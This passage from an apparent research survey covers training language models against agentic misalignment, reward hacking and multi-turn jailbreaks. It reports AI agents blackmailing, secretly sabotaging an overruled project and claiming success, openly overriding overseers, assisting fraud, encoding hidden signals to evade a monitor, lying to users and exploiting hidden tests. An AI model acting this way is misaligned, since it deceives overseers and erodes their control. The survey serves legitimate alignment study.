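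Training on three million tokens of such advice reduced misbehavior on the honeypots to about 1%, matching the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behavior.

The results depended heavily on how the replies were written. Claude drafted each user message, improved it, and wrote a first reply using instructions based on Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to think and act. Claude then reread the whole exchange with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Skipping the improvement to the user message raised misbehavior only to 2%, a change within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the 22% before any of this training.

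The table sets these results beside those for the test-like scenarios.

| Situation in the training data | Before improving the replies | After improving the replies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI faces a temptation like the test | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| A user asks for advice in a chat | 19% | About 1% |

Improving the replies mattered far more than changing the situation. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the datasets differ in size and the researchers improved the two kinds of reply in different ways. They don't report applying the final rewrite to the test-like scenarios. Three million tokens of equally careful agent examples might have worked just as well, so the experiment doesn't establish that chat is the better format.

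The advice also resembled the tests more in content than in format. The researchers started by giving Claude a summary of the problem they wanted to fix, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests. Many of the users in the resulting data could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, which is much the same choice that the AI faces in a honeypot. The lesson carried over from advising a person to acting as an agent, but it didn't have to carry over to an unrelated moral question.

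### Documents and stories

If the model had learned bad expectations about AI from its pretraining documents, better documents might correct them. The researchers tested this by training a base model, which has only been through pretraining, on synthetic documents before any chat training. Some documents discussed the constitution in the form of blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AIs that behave well.

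Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other honeypots. A narrator could explain what the character was thinking and how it handled criticism or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

Training on a large mixture of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% in the earlier experiments, because that was an average over three tests for a finished model, whereas the models here had received only a small amount of general fine-tuning after training on the documents.

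Format did matter for factual recall. The researchers turned the documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the chats and made up less about it, although the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions. This may be because models mostly learn facts from documents and learn from chat how to use them.

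The benefits also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitutional documents, and then gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions with documents and carefully written chats kept their advantage.

### Tools that the model never needs

The last main experiment changed the setting of the training examples but not the users' requests. The original reinforcement learning environments were mostly harmful requests in a chat, with a short system prompt or none. For some of them, the researchers added descriptions of tools that the model could call. They also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some of which were meant to make the harmful request seem acceptable.

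The tools did not help with the requests, and a human user was always present. Performance on the honeypots still improved faster when the training mix included these altered environments. *Teaching Claude Why* calls the reduction in misbehavior substantial in its opening summary, but its detailed results describe a "small but significant" improvement in the rate of learning.

A likely explanation is that a model trained only on plain chats can treat a list of tools as a sign that it is in a different kind of situation. Training it on harmful requests that come with tools would weaken that association, even if the model never calls one. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell which of them helped. If the tool descriptions helped, this is evidence that part of the agent format matters, although developers may be able to add that part with little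 effort.

### Why the evidence cuts both ways

Claude 4 had a great deal of safety training in chat but still resorted to blackmail when it had tools and a goal, which is evidence for including agent runs in safety training. However, the advice dataset was also chat and almost eliminated the problem, which supports the view that format matters less.

These results are compatible because Claude 4's ordinary safety chats differed from the honeypots in subject as well as format. The danger in a typical harmlessness example comes from a user's request, while in a honeypot it comes from the AI's own goal, and the AI has to decide whether that goal justifies breaking a rule. Training on harmful requests may not teach much about that decision, with or without tools. So the failure of ordinary chat data doesn't prove that chat was the wrong format.

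These experiments also don't show that chat training is enough to make an agent safe, because the models had already learned to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4 could work as an agent before the advice experiments began, so its earlier training must have included tool use, and the general fine-tuning in the document experiments contained some agent transcripts. The chats could therefore change how the models chose among actions without having to teach them how to read files or send messages. We don't know what the same chats would do for a model that had never used a tool.

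For a developer, this limits the conclusion less than it might seem to, because current models learn tool use anyway. It matters more in practice whether the *safety* examples need to include tool use, and *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that they don't always, at least when the risk is that an agent will knowingly do something wrong.

In many agent failures, the agent may not notice that there is anything to refuse, such as when an attacker splits a harmful task into pieces, as in the ReDiR experiments. Better reasons for refusing won't help much in these cases. The three honeypots, by contrast, present a fairly obvious moral choice, and all of these results come from one company's models and tests.

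### The same conversations with different lessons

One reason examples of good behavior can fail to generalize is that a set of examples usually fits several lessons, and the model may learn the wrong one. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic project, demonstrated this with preferences about cheese.

Researchers wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both included the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a belief that good things should be affordable and the other by a liking for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents discussing each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The model that had learned the affordability explanation went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion,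 while the other favored more pro-American positions on political questions.

The researchers then used the method on agents. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting goals, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. The test gave the models access to an email account, where they discovered that a company might replace them. One comparison method, based on an earlier approach called deliberative alignment, used conversations with written reasoning but no documents.

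| Training | Misbehavior, Qwen2.5-32B | Misbehavior, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

This is strong evidence that single-turn examples can change how an agent behaves, since none of the conversations resembled the long, tool-using test. Li and colleagues also varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and the documents helped at every size. But with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehavior without the documents, so for that model at least, they mostly reduced the number of conversations it needed. Each of these results comes from one training run, and a harder test might still have shown a difference.

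As with the advice dataset, the subject matter was close to that of the test. A specification about the fear of being shut down should help a model about to be replaced, but it might do nothing for an agent that follows instructions planted in a web page.

The project also tested whether explaining rules works better than adding more of them. All of the specifications had the same five core rules. One version added explanations of the values behind each rule, and another of the same length added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the core rules alone, 12% with more rules and 2% with explanations.

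### New failures in simulated deployments

Anthropic applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onward, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original agentic misalignment tests. A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for other problems by testing models from six companies in simulated workplaces. It found agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabeled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

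In one scenario, an agent does research at an AI company. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected out of concern for the model's welfare, and the project lead has overruled it. In the main example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the procedure's data with zeros, so the run finished normally but changed nothing. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead questioned it directly.

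Gemini 3.1 Pro did something like this secretly in 11 of 20 runs. The five Claude models in the comparison never did so secretly, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Opus 4.5 did this in 8 of its 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 in 13.

Telling the team is much better than hiding the change, but the agent is still overriding a decision that belongs to someone else. The follow-up doesn't show whether training a model to reason about ethics makes it more likely to act on its own conclusions, because OpenAI's two models also intervened openly, in 12 of 40 runs, and so did models from other companies. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while testing it, especially on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are a poor basis for ranking models.

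The fraud scenario is closer to the problem of harm spread over many steps. A founder gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of small tasks while he closes his startup. The agent sends investors a figure that the company's lawyer hasn't approved. It drafts a reassuring reply to an investor who questions the figure, and edits a spreadsheet to remove the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

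In a similar run, the same model recognized the problem and refused to send the first notice. In another, it overstepped by warning investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. The model didn't reliably identify the fraud, and when it did, it didn't always respond appropriately. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures in fictional settings, so these cases don't indicate how often such failures happen in real use, but they do show that good results on blackmail tests leave a lot untested.

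### Whether variety can favor reward seeking

One objection to the argument for variety, from research on reinforcement learning, is that more varied training may teach a model to do whatever earns reward. Such a model would seem to behave well wherever the reward happens to favor good behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward seeker as a model that chooses actions to get more reward in the current training episode.

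Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that no one meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread in a population. In a simple form,

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar z$ is the share of outputs that have it, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs involve guessing what the grader wants, and training makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely because they tend to score well. The share rises to 15%, even if the developer never intended to encourage guessing. The researchers' estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they measured in their experiments.

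Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward seeking more likely comes from *Physics of RL*, an analysis based on a toy mathematical model.

As a simplified example, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates that each reinforce a successful output. In a single environment, all 1,000 could reinforce a trick that works only there. If the developer spreads the updates over 100 environments, each local trick gets about 10, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could still be reinforced by all 1,000. In the toy model, if training is varied enough, this advantage can let reward seeking outcompete the local tricks even when it is very rare at the start.

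Experiments on real models have had mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs about what their grader and other people wanted, then checking whom the models sided with. Apollo Research reports that a model deliberately trained to exploit its rewards shifted toward the grader by 86% on average, compared with 33% for the original model. But vigji (2026) tried a similar test on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and found that reinforcement learning did not produce the effect. Neither experiment isolates the role of variety.

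The objection doesn't directly apply to most of the data in *Teaching Claude Why*, because the advice, documents and stories were examples to imitate and carried no reward. It does apply to the harmlessness environments with added tools, which used reinforcement learning. A reward seeker could refuse harmful requests there because refusing scores well. It might also behave well in a honeypot if it suspected a test, so a falling rate of misbehavior wouldn't distinguish it from a model with better values.

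But declining to help with serious harm also works across varied safety environments, so variety reinforces it as well as reward seeking. Reward seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than good behavior. Anthropic's experience suggests that this can happen, since selecting transcripts by its own reward model's scores produced worse results than a simple check that the AI had resisted temptation. Adding more situations that a grader misjudges could therefore make things worse.

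The greater risk probably comes from training that teaches models to code, search and complete tasks. Developers are rapidly making those environments more varied, and their automatic checks can reward a result without detecting how the model got it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit such rewards. To test whether the improvements last, they used only harmlessness environments, where good behavior and high reward were more likely to coincide.

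## The view that reward should not reach across steps

When a developer adds up reward over a long episode, training reinforces early outputs for what they lead to later. This helps when an early question lets a model give a better answer three turns later. But it also rewards early steps that make the final evaluation easier to pass, such as writing a weak test or leaving a problem out of a report the evaluator will read. Some researchers therefore want a short credit horizon, where each output gets credit only for the reward it earns at that step.

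People who hold this view worry mostly about future agents that are better at a task than the people or models judging them. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. That fails if a plan takes forty steps and the judge sees nothing wrong with any of them.

### Where an episode ends

Calling each reply an episode doesn't make training treat it as one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is the natural-looking unit the developer picks, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training directly punishes the model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update depends on anything that happens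 after July 1.

In *Agent Lightning*, each model call looks like a separate episode but is credited with the run's final return, so the incentivized episode is the whole run.

Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. A basic policy-gradient algorithm learns to take the point, as it should if the days are really separate. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith describes, another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although it ignored reward from later days. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward that accompanied it. An agent that usually gives points away usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, so giving can look like the better choice.

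A developer can also lengthen the incentivized episode by accident. For example, suppose a developer trains many copies of a model and keeps the one that does best in its final game. This favors copies that sacrifice earlier games to win the final one.

Even a short incentivized episode doesn't guarantee short-term goals. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute sessions could come to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal may earn the same reward as wanting coins only within the session. Carlsmith writes that the long-term goal could develop on its own, because goals don't come with time limits by default. He says training could also favor it, because a model with a long-term goal has a reason to score well now so that training doesn't change its goal. He thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, partly because they give the model practice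 thinking about distant consequences, but he admits that some of this is a hazy intuition.

A short episode limits a model that optimizes only for reward within that episode. If gaining control of the reward process would take at least six months, a model whose episode lasts one month has no incentive to start.

### A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted judge

The best-developed version of this view is "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA), proposed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not enough alone.

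In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The second term is the reward the agent can expect from later steps. Myopic training drops it, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. On its own, this would produce an agent with little reason to do useful groundwork, so MONA adds a reward for actions that look promising. Training then favors the action that maximizes

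$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or even a research team, and can look as far ahead as it likes. But it has to judge the action without seeing what the action led to.

The paper's main theorem is about what an agent has an incentive to control, which is anything on a causal path from its action to a reward that counts toward that action. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward. All of those rewards count toward the action, so the agent has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result and the two rewards for that action. Later rewards may still depend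 on the action, but they no longer count toward it.

This removes the agent's incentive to take actions now that would make the overseer easier to mislead later, but the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model could still develop the long-term goals that Carlsmith describes.

An agent trained with MONA can do better than its overseer could. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from the next state onward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent can pick the best action at each step even when the expert would pick a worse one.

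### Choosing between easy and thorough tests

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The reward for the second step is the share of those tests that the program passes. An overseer scores the tests from 0 to 1, and this score has a weight of 0.1, as in one of the MONA experiments. The overseer gives thorough tests a 1 and easy ones a 0.6. The program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

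| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit to the test-writing step in ordinary training | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Credit to the test-writing step under MONA | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests, even though the overseer correctly preferred the thorough ones. The developer could fix this by weighting the test score more than ten times as heavily, but only after noticing the problem. Under MONA, the weight doesn't affect which tests training favors, because the program's reward never reaches the test-writing step.

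If the overseer had given both sets of tests the same score, training with MONA would not have favored either, and the agent would have kept whatever habits it started with. MONA removes the incentive to write easy tests, but any incentive to write thorough ones has to come from the overseer.

### The three experiments

The first experiment used this kind of programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems for training to improve it.

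After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, and the difference held across ten runs of each.

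In the second experiment, the same model processed invented loan applications. It first summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan, seeing only the summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and the applicant's finances pointed to that decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

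The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the agent with ordinary training scored higher. Neither triggered the monitor much. The agent with ordinary training had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, that agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

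The monitor does not seem to have taught the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still used tone instead, probably because the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid instead of a language model, which made longer episodes practical. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for twice the reward. The researchers varied how many steps of future reward the training took into account. With one step, the agent did the task as intended, but it blocked the camera more often as the number of steps increased.

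*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from Google DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version of the experiment. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. Under MONA it never did so, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera. This is good evidence that the change in incentives matters, since that agent had already found the trick.

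These experiments show that the mechanism works where ordinary training produces a multi-step hack. In a fourth environment, it didn't produce one. Two agents could have earned more by agreeing in advance who would win each of a series of auctions. They tried this during training but never settled on it, so MONA had nothing to prevent. The experiments with language models also had only two steps, far fewer than a typical agent run.

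### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more automatic form of approval in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. Credit still stayed within one step, but the agent again learned to hide signals in its summaries, using a tone that swayed the frozen model toward the decision that matched the applicant's nationality.

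A method can therefore train on single outputs and still have the problem that MONA is meant to solve. REFUEL and COMPASS, for example, train on single replies or steps but use later outcomes to judge them, which MONA does not allow its overseer to do. Penalties carry a similar risk. If training penalizes an early step whenever the judge finds harm at the end, the agent can improve its score by avoiding the harm or by hiding it.

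### Long histories with short credit

None of this requires short training examples. In MONA's formula, the situation $s_i$ can include the entire conversation or run so far, and both the agent and the overseer can read all of it, but the reward for a step cannot depend on later results.

Applying MONA to the four-turn conversation that scored 1, 1, 1 and 0 would mean training each reply on its own score. The judge could read all four turns and mark down the last reply for acting on a false premise from the third. But the third reply would still score 1 unless the judge recognized the danger when scoring it.

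The argument against letting reward reach across steps conflicts with the whole-conversation rewards in *SaFeR-Steer* and the whole-run rewards in MOSAIC and FATE, but not with giving the model long histories. The August 2026 TRACE method, for example, gives the model full histories and rewards single replies. A developer could accept the case for training on an agent's own tool calls and still reward each call separately.

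The two sides disagree about which mistakes are worse. If reward reaches across steps, the model can learn that a clarifying question is useful even if no judge would have guessed it. If reward stays within a step, the model learns this only if the judge sees the point of the question, but it also doesn't learn tricks whose value the judge can't see.

### The costs of short credit

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to make agents less capable in some cases. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, so a human overseer probably wouldn't have approved of it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so the unexpected move could only help. When the reward is flawed, an unexpected strategy that scores well could be brilliant or could be exploiting a flaw, and the overseer may not be able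 to tell which.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The developer has to make steps small enough to judge accurately, which may be difficult if one step can contain a thousand lines of code.

A developer can compromise by giving each action credit for rewards that come a few steps later. In the grid experiment, this made agents more capable, especially when the approval was inaccurate, but also more likely to block the camera. This trade-off doesn't always hold. The paper constructs a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

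The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still catch reward hacking by monitoring. Multi-step hacks have since appeared in stronger models. In June 2026 the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. MONA is supposed to stop rewarding this kind of plan, though this case doesn't show that long credit horizons caused the behavior.

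Follow-up work has been limited. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists myopic training with approval as one way to limit optimization. It acknowledges that the method reduces performance and warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the approval.

Heath replaced the perfect judge in the grid environment with a simple trained classifier. In the best run the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that can do so little has few chances to hack the reward. The classifier also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize hacking. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would work with full training.

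MONA's approval rewards actions for their predicted long-term results, and Carlsmith warns that such rewards may teach the model to care about those results, even if every episode is short. Such predictions are also less precise than real outcomes, so they may not distinguish the intended long-term goal from a dangerous one. An overseer who approves only of plans that make sense to people would reduce the risk, but MONA's experiments didn't test what goals the agents had learned.

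### Manipulation and reward seeking in short tasks

Short episodes can produce serious manipulation too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user would respond well. It learned to target such users even when they made up only 2% of the total, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

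Most of this is single-step hacking, which MONA can't prevent. But one of the four settings involved a delayed effect. The model learned to talk users into harmful actions because they would enjoy the experience and rate its next reply more highly. Cutting credit between turns should remove that incentive, though the study didn't test this.

The researchers also trained with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result isn't good evidence that long horizons are safe.

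*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from OpenAI's o3. It tests versions of the model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. One copy of each version learned from invented documents that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

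| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. These results show that reward seeking can grow during reinforcement learning. But Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, measured it mostly on short programming tasks, and didn't vary episode length, so their results don't show that long episodes cause reward seeking.

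A shorter credit horizon might not prevent reward seeking either, because a model trained with MONA could still learn to seek the overseer's approval for its current step. A model that cared only about that approval would have no reason to plan a deception whose reward came later, but it could still break a promise whenever it expected the overseer to approve.

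## Why refusals learned on single messages fail in longer conversations

The five views rest on different assumptions about why a model refuses a harmful request in a single message but complies with it later in a conversation. If the conversational format itself causes the failure, developers need to train on conversations, but if the cause is something that conversations tend to contain, shorter examples that contain it might work as well.

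Four things usually change together as a conversation goes on. Each added turn gives the model another chance to fail. The context gets longer. The user may reveal a harmful aim gradually, so that no single message states it. The context also includes more of the model's earlier replies, and in some of them the model may already have partly complied. Each possible cause leads to different predictions and calls for different training data.

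| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Training data it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| More turns | Extra tries, or the alternation of messages itself, make attacks succeed | Better training on single replies if tries matter, conversations if the format does |
| More tokens | Harmless filler weakens refusals too | Harmful requests inside long contexts of any kind |
| Gradual disclosure | The same material works as well in one message | Examples where the aim is clear only from several parts together |
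| The model's own replies | Removing or changing those replies restores refusals | Histories that contain concessions, followed by a refusal |

Most studies of long conversations let repetition, length, earlier replies and gradual disclosure all vary at once. Salmani and Lewis note that their own experiment, in which safety fell over about fifty replies, doesn't separate the effects of the first three. Gradual disclosure can't be the main reason for that decline, though, because their adversarial user stated the harmful aim in the first message and kept pursuing it.

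### A defense trained on single exchanges

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model's internal representations change when an attack takes several turns. It studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it with a defense called circuit breakers, which another team had trained on single exchanges.

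Circuit breakers act on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each token. Let $h$ be the original model's state on a harmful example and $h'$ the defended model's state on the same example. Training reduces

$$\max(0, \cos(h, h'))$$

which is zero once the two states are at right angles. A second part of the training keeps the states on harmless examples close to what they were. When the defense works, the model refuses or its output breaks down into nonsense.

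The team that developed circuit breakers found that single-turn attacks absent from the training data succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues then used an automated attack that starts with harmless questions and moves toward a harmful aim over several turns. They ran 20 attempts at each of ten aims. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against the defended model and 64.2% of the time against the original, so the defense stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Success against the defended model ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% depending on the aim. (Most of these rates aren't multiples of 5%, so the calculation seems to leave out some of the 20 attempts.)

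Extra tries could in principle explain the whole gap between 3.8% and 54.2%, so the gap isn't strong evidence that the defense fails to generalize to conversations. The multi-turn attacker had up to ten turns and could also back up and try again ten times. If each try had a 3.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent tries would succeed 54% of the time.

That match is probably a coincidence. Many messages in a gradual attack only set up later ones, so they aren't separate attempts at the harmful goal. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also cut the same attack's budget from as many as 50 messages to 10. Its success rate against an undefended Llama 3 model of the same size fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%.

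Other attacks depended much more on the number of tries. One attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on the smaller budget. The choice of judge sometimes mattered even more. Another attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0% when Zhang and colleagues counted only the successes that three judges agreed on. A single-turn rate from one study and a multi-turn rate from another may therefore differ a lot for reasons unrelated to how the model handles conversations.

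### The same answer after different histories

The rest of Bullwinkel and colleagues' study avoids this problem because it holds the harmful answer fixed. The researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand, since the automatic judge's definition of success sometimes differed from theirs. They then had both models process the final harmful answer again, varying how much of the preceding conversation they included.

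To measure how the models represented the answer, they trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless text using only the models' internal states. They trained the classifiers on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges. On held-out data from the same source, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time.

The classifiers usually labeled a large share of the answer's tokens as harmful when the context held only the last exchange. That share tended to fall as the researchers restored more of the conversation, usually most sharply with the first additional turn. It rose again when they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the harmful material. Because the answer's wording stayed the same, the differences came from the text before it.

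The defense may have failed because training had taught the model to disrupt internal states like those in harmful single exchanges. After a series of mild questions, the same harmful content produced states closer to those for harmless text, so the defense was less likely to activate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the entire conversation history, including the model's earlier replies, into one user message. This kept the words and their order but removed the markers that show where each turn begins and who wrote it. The classifiers' readings were nearly identical to those for the original conversation, and the model generally still gave the harmful answer. If the failure had come from the turn boundaries, or from the model giving special weight to text marked as its own, removing the markers should have made the answer look more harmful to the classifiers.

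The content of the history is the more likely cause, so a developer might be able to teach the same lesson with one long message if it includes the material that makes the request hard to recognize. The test doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the two versions were about equally long. But a single extra turn often made most of the difference, which suggests that the model doesn't need a very long context to fail.

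*M2S* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks rewritten as a single message succeeded about as often as the original conversations, and more often against some models. The rewritten message can draw on everything in the conversation, including how it ended, so it may be a better attack than the original.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' detailed evidence covers only five conversations, one kind of attack, and two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. The researchers acknowledge that because their classifiers learned only from single exchanges, the classifiers may have detected some difference other than harmfulness between those exchanges and the attacks. Models that reason before they answer might represent such conversations differently.

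### How much of the conversation an attack needs

Shortening a successful attack should make it fail if its success depends on the number of turns. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest sequence of final messages that worked as well as the full attack.

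On average, about half of the messages were enough for the attack to succeed. In two-message attacks, the second message alone worked more than half the time. In a larger set of 111 successful five-message attacks, an average of 51% of the messages, or between two and three, was enough. Many of the messages in an attack therefore seem to come from the attacker's search for something that works, and the model would have failed without them.

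The measure probably understates how much history a reliable attack needs, because it counts a short sequence that succeeds when replayed even if the full sequence would succeed more often. Attacks that need two or three messages are also still conversations, so these results don't show that single messages cover every attack.

The same researchers tested how far reward needs to reach when training a defense. Their guard model reads the conversation so far and decides at each turn whether to let the reply through. In the original training method, each decision gets credit for its own reward and for all later ones:

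$$A_i = \sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j$$

Wei and colleagues limited this sum to the rewards from the next $K$ turns, with $K$ ranging from zero to the full conversation. The choice of $K$ made almost no difference once they chose the best blocking cutoff for each guard on separate data. The standard deviation across windows was 0.16% on their main accuracy measure, and a guard trained only on the current turn's reward did nearly as well as one trained on all later rewards. Longer windows had seemed better when every guard used the same cutoff.

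Every guard still received the whole conversation history, so this is evidence for combining long contexts with crediting each decision only with its immediate reward, as MONA does. But a guard only allows or blocks replies, while a chat model's replies also influence what the user says next, so a chat model may have more to learn from later rewards.

### Adding length without a conversation

Long contexts could weaken refusals even if they contain nothing relevant. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents by adding between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. The harmful request stayed the same, and its aim was explicit.

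Refusal rates moved in different directions when the researchers put random padding after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding increased |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high |
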